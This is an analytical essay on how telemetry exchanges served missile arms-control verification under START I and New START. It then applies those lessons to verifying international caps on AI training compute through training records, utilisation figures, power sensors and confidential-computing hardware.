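The labelled readings do not include thrust, and without it, acceleration gives only ratios of weight. START therefore required each side to declare throw-weights and to notify the other of the throw-weight demonstrated in particular flight tests. The receiver could then calculate the implied thrust from the declared weight and the measured acceleration. To go undetected, a false declaration would have to be consistent with every other flight using the same engine, with radar observations, and with any unlabelled pressure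 reading that analysts had identified.

### The acceleration profile

The testing side also had to calculate the missile's acceleration and send the result, known as the acceleration profile. It covered every stage and the dispensing mechanism, including the early part of the flight that American antennas had usually missed. The protocol required at least five values a second, with a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared, along three fixed axes. Because an accelerometer turns with the missile, the testing side had to convert its readings to these axes. The receiver could then add up the values to find the missile's speed and direction.

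With the required precision, the accuracy of the calculated weight depends on how hard the missile is accelerating. At 30 metres per second squared, an error of 0.1 changes the weight by only a third of a percent. For the 5,000-kilogram dispensing mechanism in the earlier example, accelerating at 2.00 metres per second squared, the same error changes it by 5 percent, or 250 kilograms. That would have equalled SALT II's entire tolerance, but it is well inside START's 21 percent.

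In that example, releasing one re-entry vehicle raised the acceleration by only 0.08, less than the permitted error in a single value. An analyst could still detect the release by averaging many values. A 50-second burn gives 250 values, and if their errors are independent, the error in the average falls to about 0.006. If the errors are not independent, the release might be hard to see in the profile, which is one reason the release times and original accelerometer readings were also useful.

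The limited precision also gave the testers some protection. A constant error of 0.1 metres per second squared over a 50-second burn adds up to five metres per second, enough to move an ICBM's calculated impact point by many kilometres. A profile that only just met the standard would therefore be fairly good evidence of throw-weight but poor evidence of accuracy. It is unclear whether the negotiators chose the figure for this reason.

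According to the U.S. Department of State's *Provision of Tapes and Data Associated with the Analysis of Telemetric Information*, the profile had to continue for at least ten seconds after the last procedure for releasing a re-entry vehicle. This prevented a tester from ending the record after the permitted number of releases and then rehearsing another. The profile could end earlier only if the missile no longer responded to control signals, and the profile then had to include that reason. The tapes, summaries, interpretive data and profile for a flight all had to arrive together so the receiver could compare them at once.

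A tester also had to provide the profile if it left out the accelerometer. It had to use all relevant measurements, including those from its own ground radars, or give an engineering estimate if it had none.

### How tapes and broadcasts check each other

A recording made by the side under inspection is weak evidence unless the other side can check it, and the open broadcast made that possible. Wherever American stations had recorded part of a flight, the Russian tape had to match their recording. The Americans could also use the tape to fill in passages they had missed or received badly, and to see how well their own equipment had performed.

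The tester did not know exactly which passages the other side had recorded, so altering any part of a tape risked detection. If the Americans had recorded 60 percent of a flight and the Russians changed one short passage at random, the change would have a 40 percent chance of going unnoticed. If the Russians did this on three such flights, the chance that all three changes would go unnoticed would be about 6 percent.

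This calculation, like the one Milburn and Watman made in 1979, assumes too much. Russian engineers knew the geography as well as the Americans did, and would have altered the first minutes of the flight, which the other side was least likely to have recorded. The protection against altered tapes was therefore weakest for the parts of the flight where the tapes were most valuable.

Physics makes this kind of forgery harder but not impossible. The acceleration recorded during the first stage, added up over time, must match the missile's speed and height when American sensors first detected it. If thrust is steady, acceleration must also rise in step with the mass lost as propellant burns. A forger would have to alter acceleration, tank levels, chamber pressure and the profile consistently on every flight of that missile.

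START greatly reduced the problem that Graybeal had described, but complaining about a mismatch was still awkward. A government that accused the other of altering a passage would disclose that it had a good recording of that passage. It could complain freely only about faults visible in the delivered material, such as a missing track, a gap not listed in the summary, or a profile that did not match the tape.

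### The exceptions

Both governments wanted to keep some data private, mostly about re-entry vehicles. Article X allowed each side to encrypt or encapsulate measurements on at most eleven flight tests a year. No more than four of those tests could involve any one missile type that had flown with a dispensing mechanism, and a flight that used both methods counted twice. The protocol narrowed this permission further. The table lists each exception, the data it protected, and the evasion its conditions were likely to prevent.

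| Exception | Conditions | What the tester could protect | Evasion prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption on one existing type | Two flights a year; front section only, after it separates | Behaviour of the re-entry vehicle | Hiding the stages or the releases |
| Encryption on former and retired types | Front section only, after it separates | Payloads on old boosters | Hiding changes to the booster |
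| Encapsulation during re-entry | Only while the vehicle cannot transmit; tape handed over if recovered | Meaning of the readings | Recording a whole flight in a capsule |
| Encapsulation on Minuteman II | Whole flight, but re-entry vehicle data only | Meaning of the readings | Extending the practice to newer missiles |
| No format description for re-entry vehicle broadcasts | No stage or dispensing data in those broadcasts | Layout and meaning of the readings | Routing booster data through the vehicle |
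| Encryption of payloads sent into space | Only once in orbit or at escape velocity | A satellite's own data | Calling an ordinary missile test a space launch |

The words "after it separates" divide the data relevant to START's limits from most of the rest. The tester could not encrypt the data showing the jump in acceleration at release, from which a re-entry vehicle's weight can be calculated. The vehicle's later measurements concern its heat shield, stability and accuracy, none of which START limited.

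The receiving side could also check whether the tester had met this condition. It received a tape of even the encrypted signal, and the labelled readings gave the time of separation. If encryption began before separation, the tester had broken the rule.

A state that encrypted telemetry from an existing missile type also had to name the type at least 30 days before the first encrypted flight, and could not switch to another type until it had retired that one. This stopped a state from moving the exception to whichever missile was at a sensitive stage of development, as the Soviets might have wished to do with the SS-25.

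Encapsulation had a physical justification. A vehicle re-entering the atmosphere at high speed is surrounded by plasma, a layer of charged particles that blocks radio signals, so engineers have to record data from that phase on board. The protocol required the vehicle, where possible, to broadcast its measurements before and after the blackout, and afterwards to transmit some of the data recorded during it. A listener could then compare that portion with the tape. A vehicle that hit the ground while still inside the plasma did not have to transmit the recorded data, and testers did not have to fit a transmitter solely for this purpose.

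Minuteman II, an older American ICBM, recorded its re-entry vehicle data on board throughout the flight, and redesigning it would have been difficult and expensive. The exception was a concession to the Americans, but a fairly harmless one because the Soviets would get any recording the Americans recovered.

Some of these conditions still depended on the tester's word, since only the tester knew whether crews had recovered a capsule or whether a broadcast had been possible after a blackout. "When possible" left room for the sort of argument that START otherwise avoided, but the discretion covered re-entry data, which the other side needed least.

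The space exception needed its own safeguard because a rocket that launches satellites can be much the same as one that carries warheads. Article V banned tests of missiles with re-entry vehicles from space launch facilities. According to the American commentary, the ban was meant to prevent data denial.

### Who could see the data

START restricted the release of telemetry, though it made most of its other data public, including the numbers and dimensions of missiles. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, an annex that the commission added, a government could not publish tapes or interpretive data that it had received from another. It could share them only with officials who needed them to carry out the treaty. Each government could still publish its own tapes and data.

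The rule kept other countries from seeing missile data they could have used to plan defences or improve their own designs, without reducing what Washington and Moscow learned about each other's missiles. This made the exchange safer for both, but it reduced public accountability. Outside experts had been unable to judge the American charge of 1984 because they could not see the recordings, and under START they still could not see them.

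### START I in practice, 1994 to 2009

Two days before signing the treaty, each government pledged as a gesture of goodwill to stop all encryption and jamming on flight tests, starting 120 days after signature. The pledge was stricter than the treaty because it made no exceptions. It was to last for a year or until the treaty entered into force, whichever came first, so it would have lapsed in late November 1992. START entered into force on 5 December 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up and four of its former republics had become parties. In the two years between those dates, neither the pledge in its original form nor the treaty required open telemetry.

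The commission spent much of its time on practical matters. A list published by the U.S. Department of Defense has 55 numbered agreements, nine of them on telemetry. These nine cover the supply of playback equipment, training and spare parts, the publication rule, and the contents of tape summaries. An annex reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information* allowed up to 14 technicians to visit the other country to repair the machines or learn to use them.

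The commission also relaxed two deadlines. The amended text in the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002) gave the testing side 65 days instead of 50 to deliver the material, and 45 days instead of 30 to answer a complaint. These changes delayed a final answer by up to a month. The delay was tolerable because a new missile took years to develop, and a deadline both sides could meet was more useful than one they regularly missed. Under another amendment, testers no longer had to give track numbers and recording formats for encrypted portions of a tape.

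START I's telemetry rules also applied to American programmes with little connection to nuclear forces. The Army used old missile stages to launch targets for missile defence tests, and other agencies used them to put satellites into orbit. If the first stage came from a missile that START covered, the launch counted as a flight test. According to the U.S. Army paper, the United States gave the Russians the telemetry tapes from such space launches within 65 days. For a target built on a retired missile, the Army could encrypt telemetry from the front section but not from the booster.

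In its 2005 report to Congress on arms control agreements, the State Department complained that Russia had not provided all the telemetry material that START required for some flight tests. In its 2010 report, the department called START's implementation a success overall but said that several long-standing compliance issues were still unresolved when the treaty expired. Neither report gives enough detail for an outsider to judge how much the missing material mattered.

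The 2005 complaint was nevertheless easier to make than the 1984 charge. American officials could check a delivery against the protocol's list of required items and say what was missing, without estimating how much the omission had hindered their analysts or disclosing what their antennas had received. Russia could dispute whether an item was required, but it could no longer respond by asking which data the Americans needed.

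START's telemetry rules expired with the treaty on 5 December 2009, and New START later replaced them with an exchange covering only a few launches a year.

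## New START: telemetry from a few launches chosen by the tester

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010 to replace START I, which had expired in December 2009. The new treaty left out most of the limits that telemetry had helped to check and kept only a much smaller telemetry exchange. Each side chose which of its launches to include and could encrypt all the others.

### Limits that no longer depended on flight data

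START I counted warheads by missile type. If a type counted as carrying ten, every deployed missile of that type used up ten places under the limit, even if it carried fewer. Flight tests mattered because they showed how many re-entry vehicles a type could release. New START instead counted the re-entry vehicles actually mounted on each deployed missile, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an official American guide to the text.

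The treaty also set no limit on throw-weight and let each side develop and deploy new types of missile. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation pointed out that the United States did not need to determine a new missile's launch-weight or throw-weight, since it no longer had to distinguish the missile from an existing type. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, also said that the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify compliance.

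SALT II had banned encryption only if it impeded verification. Under New START's limits, that rule would have let both sides encrypt all their telemetry, because none of it was needed to verify compliance. Disclosing it still harmed the tester's security in the way Coe and Vaynman describe.

### The Russian objection

Telemetry was one of the last obstacles in the talks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), Russia strongly resisted any duty to broadcast and exchange it. The Russians argued that the obligation would be unequal because they were developing new missiles, while the Americans were only occasionally testing old ones. Under the same rules, Russia would have disclosed data on its new missiles, while American data would mostly have added to what Russia had learnt from 15 years of START I tapes.

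That was a fair description of the imbalance in 2010. But the imbalance resulted from each country's choice of what to build, and it would have shrunk or reversed once the United States began testing a new missile.

Russia also linked the issue to missile defence. Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, said in Vladivostok at the end of 2009 that if the Americans wanted information on new Russian offensive weapons, Russia wanted information on new American defensive ones. In *New START Verification*, a brief for the Arms Control Association, Thielmann (2010) saw some logic in this, since American interceptors might one day be aimed at Russian missiles. But he argued that data on defences could not count as a verification measure, because the treaty was not going to limit them. The same reasoning weakened the American request, because the treaty was not going to limit new Russian missiles either.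 Thielmann left open whether the treaty's terms could justify exchanges on the START I model.

American officials kept asking for telemetry anyway. Ellen Tauscher, the under secretary of state for arms control, said they had always expected the treaty to include some to build confidence. The Congressional Research Service cites a press report that new and mostly classified technologies could supply the same information without Russian help, although American intelligence agencies had found the START I exchange useful. In early 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, wrote that the administration was under pressure to keep START I's telemetry rules, partly because some senators would react badly to losing the data.

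The two sides apparently reached a compromise in January 2010, when the national security adviser, General James Jones, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Mike Mullen, visited Moscow. The United States gave up a general ban on encryption, and Russia agreed to exchange telemetry from a small number of flights each year.

### How the exchange worked

Under Article IX of New START, the two sides exchanged telemetry by mutual agreement and "on a parity basis". Early each year, the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission discussed the previous year's launches of ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles and agreed how many launches, up to five, each side would share telemetry from. The number had to be the same for both sides and both had to agree to it, so in practice the less willing government set it. Each side chose which of its own launches to include.

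Under the telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, a side had to decide before a launch whether it might later share the flight's telemetry. If so, its launch notice had to include the broadcast frequencies, to the nearest tenth of a megahertz, and the modulation methods. The side could not encrypt the shareable telemetry from that flight or obstruct access to the signal. On every other flight it could use "any method of denying access", which would include the jamming, narrow beaming and encryption that START I had banned.

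The frequencies helped the other side make its own recording of the broadcast and later check the tape against it. The tester could include a flight in this pool without handing over the tape. It could therefore leave several flights unencrypted and hand over a tape of only one, or put a single flight in the pool and encrypt the rest of the year's tests.

The exchange excluded data from re-entry vehicles, which the tester could encrypt even on a flight whose other telemetry it meant to share. The annex required recordings, summaries and interpretive data, but no acceleration profile. The interpretive data had to show where each reading was in the digital stream, though the tester could identify a reading by a code instead of a name.

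The commissioners also limited how much of each flight the two sides would share. On 7 February 2012 they signed several documents, including the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), which set procedures for demonstrating playback equipment, and Agreement Number 2, which set the limits on recordings. The recording began when the first stage ignited and ended with the command to separate the dispensing mechanism from the last stage. If the missile went out of control before that, the recording ended within a second. The only readings that the testing side clearly had to name were those needed to identify the separation command.

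The cut-off removed much of what had made START I's tapes useful for counting warheads and estimating weights. The dispensing mechanism releases the re-entry vehicles after it separates, so the tape contained no releases. If the thrust was known, an analyst could still use the last stage's acceleration to estimate the combined mass of the payload and the nearly empty stage, but would have to guess how much of that mass was the stage. In the earlier example of a 5,200-kilogram payload, overestimating the empty stage by 300 kilograms would mean underestimating the payload by the same amount, or almost 6 percent.

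Tapes could also arrive later than under START I, which eventually gave the testing side 65 days after a flight to deliver them. Under New START, the commission first had to agree on how many launches to cover, within 65 days of the start of the next calendar year, and the two sides then had 60 days to deliver the tapes. In October 2015 the commissioners extended the 65-day limit to 120 days. On 19 April 2016 they decided on the 2015 launches, so a tape of a January 2015 flight was not due until 18 June 2016, about 17 months later.

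### What a hand-picked flight can show

If the monitoring side chose flights at random, it could learn about the flights it did not see, because the tester could not know in advance which flights to sanitize. Under New START the tester chooses, so it can keep any flight out of the sample.

Suppose a country flies ten missiles a year and wants to hide something about three of them. The table shows the chance that the other side receives the recording from at least one of those three flights.

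| Recordings shared | Chosen at random | Chosen by the tester |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ten | 30% | 0% |
| Five of the ten | 92% | 0% |
| One a year for eight years | 94% | 0% |

The tester's column stays at zero as long as there are enough harmless flights to fill the quota. With seven harmless flights a year, even the treaty's maximum of five would not have forced the tester to reveal anything sensitive. Raising the quota would therefore have helped much less than critics of the small exchange tended to assume, unless the two sides also changed who chose the launches.

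If a tape chosen by the tester matches the monitoring side's own recordings, the monitoring side can be fairly sure that a missile of the declared type performed at least as well as the tape shows in that test. It cannot assume that this is the best the missile can do. It also cannot use a series of such tapes to estimate how often the missile fails, because the tester has every reason to leave out failures.

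The monitoring side could also use the tape to test its own instruments. If American radars had tracked a Russian missile whose tape Russia later handed over, analysts could find the channel that recorded acceleration and compare its readings with the radar estimate. They could then correct for any error when tracking encrypted flights, though the correction would be less reliable for a new type of missile.

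The choice of flights was also a weak clue to which programmes a country preferred to protect, since it might share telemetry only from its oldest missile year after year. But New START expressly permitted it to withhold telemetry from all its other flights, so withholding data on a new missile was not evidence of cheating.

A random draw would have been hard to combine with the right to encrypt. If the commission had drawn launches after the year ended, each tester would have had to broadcast every flight openly in case it was drawn, which would have amounted to START I's general ban on encryption. The tester might instead have encrypted everything and handed over the key for any flight drawn. With most ciphers, only the true key turns the listener's recording into sensible data, so the other side could have used the key to check the tester's tape. This check would not work with a one-time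 pad, because the tester could invent a key that turned the same recording into any data it chose.

### Counting warheads on the missile

New START relied on inspections to verify compliance with its warhead limit. Twice a year each side declared how many warheads it had on deployed missiles, in total and at each base. When inspectors arrived at a missile or submarine base, the hosts told them how many re-entry vehicles were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles. Each side could conduct up to ten of these inspections a year.

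The hosts had to declare warhead numbers before the inspectors chose a missile, so a false declaration about any missile might be exposed. *New START and Verification* (2011), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, quotes odds calculated by Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists. If Russia overloaded 10 percent of its missiles, ten random inspections would have about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one. If it overloaded 20 percent, the chance would be about 90 percent. Oelrich assumed that inspectors could choose freely among all the missiles, but they could not choose mobile missiles at maintenance facilities for a warhead count, so a determined cheat could have improved its odds of avoiding detection.

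An inspection of this kind reveals very little besides the number of re-entry vehicles. The hosts could cover the vehicles to hide their shape, provided that inspectors could still count them. If the hosts said that an object on the missile was not nuclear, inspectors could test it with a neutron detector. In 2017 the commissioners agreed that any detector that could measure other kinds of radiation had to leave the country. Gamma rays, for example, can reveal details of a warhead's materials, whereas a neutron count mainly shows whether nuclear material is present.

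The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) objected that under these restrictions neutron detectors might miss warheads made with highly enriched uranium. This is physically correct, because the material emits few neutrons, and a warhead without plutonium might have passed as ballast. Covers also hindered inspections. Russia had complained for years under START I that a single hard cover over the front of the American Trident missile prevented its inspectors from confirming the warhead count. In 2014 the two sides agreed that the Americans would measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the third-stage motor twice in front of the inspectors. The average had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark of 23 or 24 centimetres, depending on the cover, to show that the Americans had fitted it in the same way as at a demonstration in 2005.

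The Congressional Research Service notes that START I inspectors also picked up useful information about weapons, facilities and procedures unrelated to the treaty's limits. Thielmann observes that counterintelligence officers dislike having foreign inspectors near military personnel who know secrets. But the hosts could see where the inspectors went and what they measured, while a country monitored from a distant listening post cannot see what is being collected.

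### Intelligence value and verification value

The Heritage Foundation called the telemetry exchange "a symbolic gesture". It predicted that Russia would share telemetry from its ageing missiles and encrypt the tests of its new ones, sharply reducing American understanding of Russian forces. It argued that the United States would then be less able to judge Russian compliance and the threat from Russian missiles.

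The argument about compliance was weak because no limit in the treaty depended on how much a missile could lift. The argument about the threat was better, because a country with spare capacity on its missiles could quickly add warheads if it left the treaty, and telemetry would help the other side estimate how many. Russia, for example, had declared six warheads for its new Bulava submarine-launched missile under START I, but Russian sources claimed it could carry ten. But a larger exchange under the 2012 rules would not have settled the Bulava question, because the recordings stopped before any warheads were released.

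Thielmann had answered the general complaint before the treaty was finished. He acknowledged that verification measures often help a country learn about its opponent, but argued that governments could justify including them only if they helped check the agreed limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation applied the same test when it defended New START, and added that exchanging telemetry from up to five launches a year was "a nice win" for transparency.

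Thielmann's principle is a sensible guide to negotiation. Each side wants to limit what it gives away, and a state that can demand data simply because they are interesting could always ask for more. But the principle takes the treaty's limits as given. Heritage also objected that the treaty had dropped the limits on missile size and on the number of warheads tested. If negotiators had kept those limits, telemetry would have had a verification purpose again. The principle also does not justify the telemetry exchange that New START did include, which the treaty's defenders welcomed as a bonus.

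The best argument for that exchange is that it might reduce suspicion. According to the Congressional Research Service, most analysts agree that START I's telemetry gave each side a better understanding of the other's missiles, which may have prevented worst-case estimates. But those estimates tend to concern new missiles, and New START let each side leave those missiles out of the exchange.

The critics were also comparing New START with START I, which had already expired. In June 2010 neither government was required to share telemetry, so rejecting the new treaty would not have restored START I's exchange of telemetry tapes.

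### One launch a year

The decisions published by the U.S. Department of Defense show that the two sides never came close to five. On 7 February 2012 they agreed to exchange telemetry from one launch each, conducted between the treaty's entry into force and the end of 2011. They made the same decision every year through April 2019, when they agreed on one launch each from 2018, bringing the total to eight launches for each side.

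The Daily Signal, a news site run by the Heritage Foundation, immediately criticised the 2012 decision, saying that American negotiators had given in to Russia and set a bad precedent. The outcome is what one would expect under the parity rule if either government wanted to give as little as possible. It also suggests that the Americans did not think a second Russian tape was worth a major concession. They could not offer what Putin had asked for, because the Senate, in approving the treaty, had barred the government from giving Russia telemetry from missile defence tests.

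Nobody outside the two governments can easily check whether Russia shared telemetry only from old missiles, as critics predicted. The published decisions give the number of launches but not which missiles were launched, and under the treaty neither side could release information it had received unless the other agreed.

The two sides used New START's other verification measures much more often than telemetry exchanges. By early 2021 they had carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*.

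Because of the Covid-19 pandemic, inspections stopped in the spring of 2020, and SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, reports that the commission did not meet that year. The Department's collection has no decision on telemetry after April 2019, and it is unclear whether the two sides exchanged any recordings between 2020 and 2022.

### Suspension and expiry

In February 2021 the two governments extended New START by five years, the longest extension it allowed. Inspections did not resume, and from 2022 the United States accused Russia of refusing to allow them. On 21 February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty. It formally notified Washington on 28 February and stopped sending data and notifications the same day. The United States said that the suspension had no legal force and that Russia was violating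 the treaty.

The United States responded in stages. It withheld its own data update in March. On 1 June it stopped most notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrews, and announced that it would not provide telemetry. According to Inside Defense, a trade publication, the State Department explained that the treaty required an exchange on an agreed number of launches and that Russia refused to meet to agree on one. By that reasoning, the United States could stop sending telemetry without first accusing Russia of a violation.

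The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, covering 2024, found that Russia had failed in its duty to discuss and agree on how many 2023 launches the two sides would share telemetry from. As a result, neither side received any telemetry in 2024.

The same report helps test the claim that telemetry was unnecessary for verification. The department said that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2024. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia had reported 1,549, according to the Arms Control Association. American officials had high confidence that there had been no large breach but thought that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. They blamed their uncertainty on the loss of inspections, data updates and notifications, and did not mention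 telemetry.

In September 2025 Russia proposed that both countries keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Washington did not respond, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. The commission's telemetry agreements expired with it, since each was to last only as long as the treaty. The treaty's bans on jamming the other side's satellites and listening posts, and on hiding missiles from them, also expired.

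The 1988 agreement on launch notices and a 1989 agreement requiring notice of major strategic exercises did not depend on New START. In 2023 the United States said it was still sending notices under both. Neither agreement restricts encryption, so a tester may now encode every channel of every flight.

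## Training records as evidence for an agreement on AI

No international agreement limits how much computing a country may use to train an AI system, but researchers have been working out how governments could verify one, often starting from a cap on the size of training runs. A state bound by such a cap would have to show that its developers had stayed below it, and the best evidence would be the records the developers keep for their own engineers. Like telemetry, those records contain far more information than is needed to verify compliance.

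To train an AI model, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. This takes thousands of specialised chips and often lasts months. Developers measure the amount of training in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a guide to verification, the most capable systems tend to be trained at the largest scale, so the number of operations is a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. The longer study behind the guide, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), treats a cap on training operations as a stand-in for a better rule that the field does not yet know how to write, such as one requiring international approval of a developer's safety case.

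Two papers from 2023 set the direction of this research. Shavit's *Verifying Agreements on Large-Scale ML Training via Compute Monitoring* described how chips could help inspectors check a training run. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* compared Shavit's approach with half a century of nuclear inspections, and gave a tamper-evident log of each chip's activity as an example of what the chips could provide. In 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* described ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres, and borrowed the term "national technical means" for those that need little or no access.

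### What a training run leaves behind

A developer knows how many chips it used to train a model, of what type, and for how long. It also tracks utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that goes into useful work. Utilisation is usually well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Meters record the cluster's power use. At intervals the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, so that it does not lose weeks of work in a crash. It also has the training data and the code.

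Verification proposals would use nearly all of this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme, developed mostly at the RAND Corporation, in which organisations would declare their model weights, training and usage data, and training code. They would also declare intermediate results and utilisation figures where the checking procedure needed them.

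A training run, unlike a missile in flight, broadcasts no data that a foreign antenna can pick up. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much electricity it can draw, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that other states cannot reliably learn the details of the computations inside. Training records are therefore closer to an encapsulated recording than to an open broadcast, because other states see only what the developer hands over. An AI agreement would have to create an independent measurement before anyone could check a developer's records the way START I's parties checked tapes.

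Training records are also more valuable to a thief than telemetry. A rival who copies a final checkpoint can run the model on its own chips, whereas an American analyst who read an SS-18 tape learned only how well the missile flew. Baker and colleagues therefore regard weights and algorithms as the most sensitive things a developer would declare. They are less worried about declaring the ownership and location of large clusters, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

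### Checking a run against a limit of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose that an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer uses 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵

The run reached 62 percent of the limit, so the answer the agreement requires is "below". From the calculation, the inspectors have also learned how large the developer's cluster is, how efficiently its engineers use it and how long they trained the model.

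Inspectors could not clear this run without some information about utilisation, the most sensitive of these figures. If they knew only the number of chips and the dates, they would have to allow for the chips running at full speed, which gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, well over the limit. To clear the run, they need to know only that utilisation stayed below about 64 percent, not that it was 40 percent. If the same cluster had trained for 57 days or fewer, the run would have been legal even at full speed, and the inspectors would not have needed to ask about utilisation.

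Negotiators could cap chip-days, the number of chips multiplied by days of use. On chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, 10²⁶ operations at full speed takes about 1.16 million chip-days. The rule would resemble START I's, which attributed a set number of warheads to each missile type. Developers could keep their efficiency secret, but the rule would count operations that their chips never performed. A developer running at 80 percent of full speed could also do twice as much training under the cap as one running at 40 percent, so the rule would restrict developers with less skilled engineers more.

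Inspectors could also estimate the computation used in training from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 20.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Sharing this calculation would reveal the size of the model and the amount of data, but not the cluster or its efficiency. The rule does not hold for designs that use only some of their weights on each token, so inspectors would also need to know something about the design.

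The table lists the main records, how each would help to check the limit, and what else it would show.

| Record | Use in checking the limit | Surplus information |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Maximum operations per second | Size of the cluster, dependence on suppliers |
| Start and end dates | Converts the rate into a total | Pace of development, likely release date |
| Utilisation | Turns the maximum into an estimate | Engineering efficiency |
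| Power draw | Independent check on utilisation | Interruptions, type of work on the chips |
| Checkpoints | Let inspectors repeat part of the run | The model itself |
| Training data | Number of tokens; needed to repeat part of the run | Sources, filtering methods, personal or secret material |
| Code | Operations per token; needed to repeat part of the run | Algorithms and model design |

Inspectors need more of this evidence the closer a run came to the limit. In the example, the run would be legal even if the estimate missed more than a third of the operations actually performed, so rough evidence is enough. If a developer stopped at 9.8 × 10²⁵, inspectors would need an error below about 2 percent and would have to look much more closely. Distance from the limit also mattered for the SS-25, whose estimated excess throw-weight was so large that sizeable errors would not have eliminated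 it. An AI agreement could therefore ask for little evidence from runs far below the limit and more from those near it.

### Work that the developer leaves out

A cheater would normally declare too little. Suppose the chips in the example ran at 70 percent utilisation, performing 1.09 × 10²⁶ operations, but the developer declared only 40 percent, which kept it within the limit. Every figure it declared could be accurate, so the inspectors would have to find the operations it left out.

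Baker and colleagues divide verification into three parts. Inspectors would check that declared work happened as described and complied with the rules, that known clusters did no undeclared work, and that no large cluster was hidden elsewhere. One check cannot make up for shortcomings in another, since a cheating state will choose the check it is most likely to get past.

Researchers suggest finding hidden work on a known cluster by attaching sensors to the chips and comparing the readings with the declaration. If the chips were doing something else, the declared job would look unnecessarily slow, the cluster would draw more power than the job needed, or its pattern of power use would look wrong. Power meters can be simple and reveal little about a model. But to decide whether a job is "unnecessarily slow", inspectors have to know how fast it ought to run, which depends on the developer's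 code and engineering. They therefore need some of the surplus information to interpret even the least intrusive measurement. The researchers still list modelling the best achievable utilisation for a given job as an unsolved problem.

Another method is to tap the network that connects the chips and compare a random sample of the traffic with what the declared run should have produced. Capturing all communication between chips would require redesigning equipment that is often proprietary or packaged with the chips. Taps further out would capture less. The traffic would have to be unencrypted, or the inspectors' equipment would need the key. The dispute over telemetry encryption could therefore recur in data centres, although sealed equipment could analyse the traffic without passing it on to anyone.

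Baker and colleagues count six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest. OpenAI's paper on its 2023 model GPT-4 lists 287 contributors without counting Microsoft's staff, so hiding a comparable run would take many accomplices. To keep interviews from straying into secrets, the researchers would limit the questions to an agreed list. They acknowledge that interviews would become less effective if AI systems took over more of the engineering and fewer people knew about each run.

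### Hardware that gives only an answer

The most direct way to remove the surplus would be to have a machine process the records and output only whether the run was legal. Many high-end chips already support confidential computing, which could do part of this. Two parties encrypt their data and agree on the only program that may use it. Both can read the program beforehand. The chip runs it without revealing the data to anyone and digitally signs the result to prove that it came from that program. In the example, the program would add up the operations in the chips' logs and print the word "below".

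NVIDIA, Huawei, Google and Graphcore had introduced or announced versions of confidential computing by 2025, and developers had released open-source software for a limited kind of certificate that records how a chip produced a result. The UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety evaluations privately. The developer was cooperating, so the pilot did not test whether the hardware would withstand a government determined to cheat.

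Such hardware has a poor record of resisting attack. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and researchers who found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. MIRI warns that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the private key with which a chip signs its messages. MIRI was discussing chips that report their location, but a government with the key could also sign a false training record. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the price of 4 million NVIDIA H100 chips, a model from 2022, at $120 billion.

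A second difficulty is that each side would have to trust chips that the other may have designed or made. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips this way.

Even a perfect machine can reveal more than intended if inspectors may choose their questions. After asking "Is the run below 10²⁶ operations?", they could ask whether it is below half that figure, then, if the answer is no, below three-quarters, and so on. Ten of these follow-up questions would narrow the total to a range about a thousandth as wide as the limit. An agreement would therefore have to fix the question and how often inspectors may ask it. Baker and colleagues describe options ranging from a single yes or no to an unlimited flow of intermediate results, with a fixed allowance of extra information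 in between.

A bare answer of "above" would also cause problems. The inspectors might ask for clarification, demand a closer look or insist on a pause in the cluster's work. If a logging fault had produced a false alarm, the developer could probably show that it had complied only by opening the records it wanted to keep private. Hardware of this kind would therefore protect a compliant state only as long as nothing went wrong.

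### A checking facility that neither side controls alone

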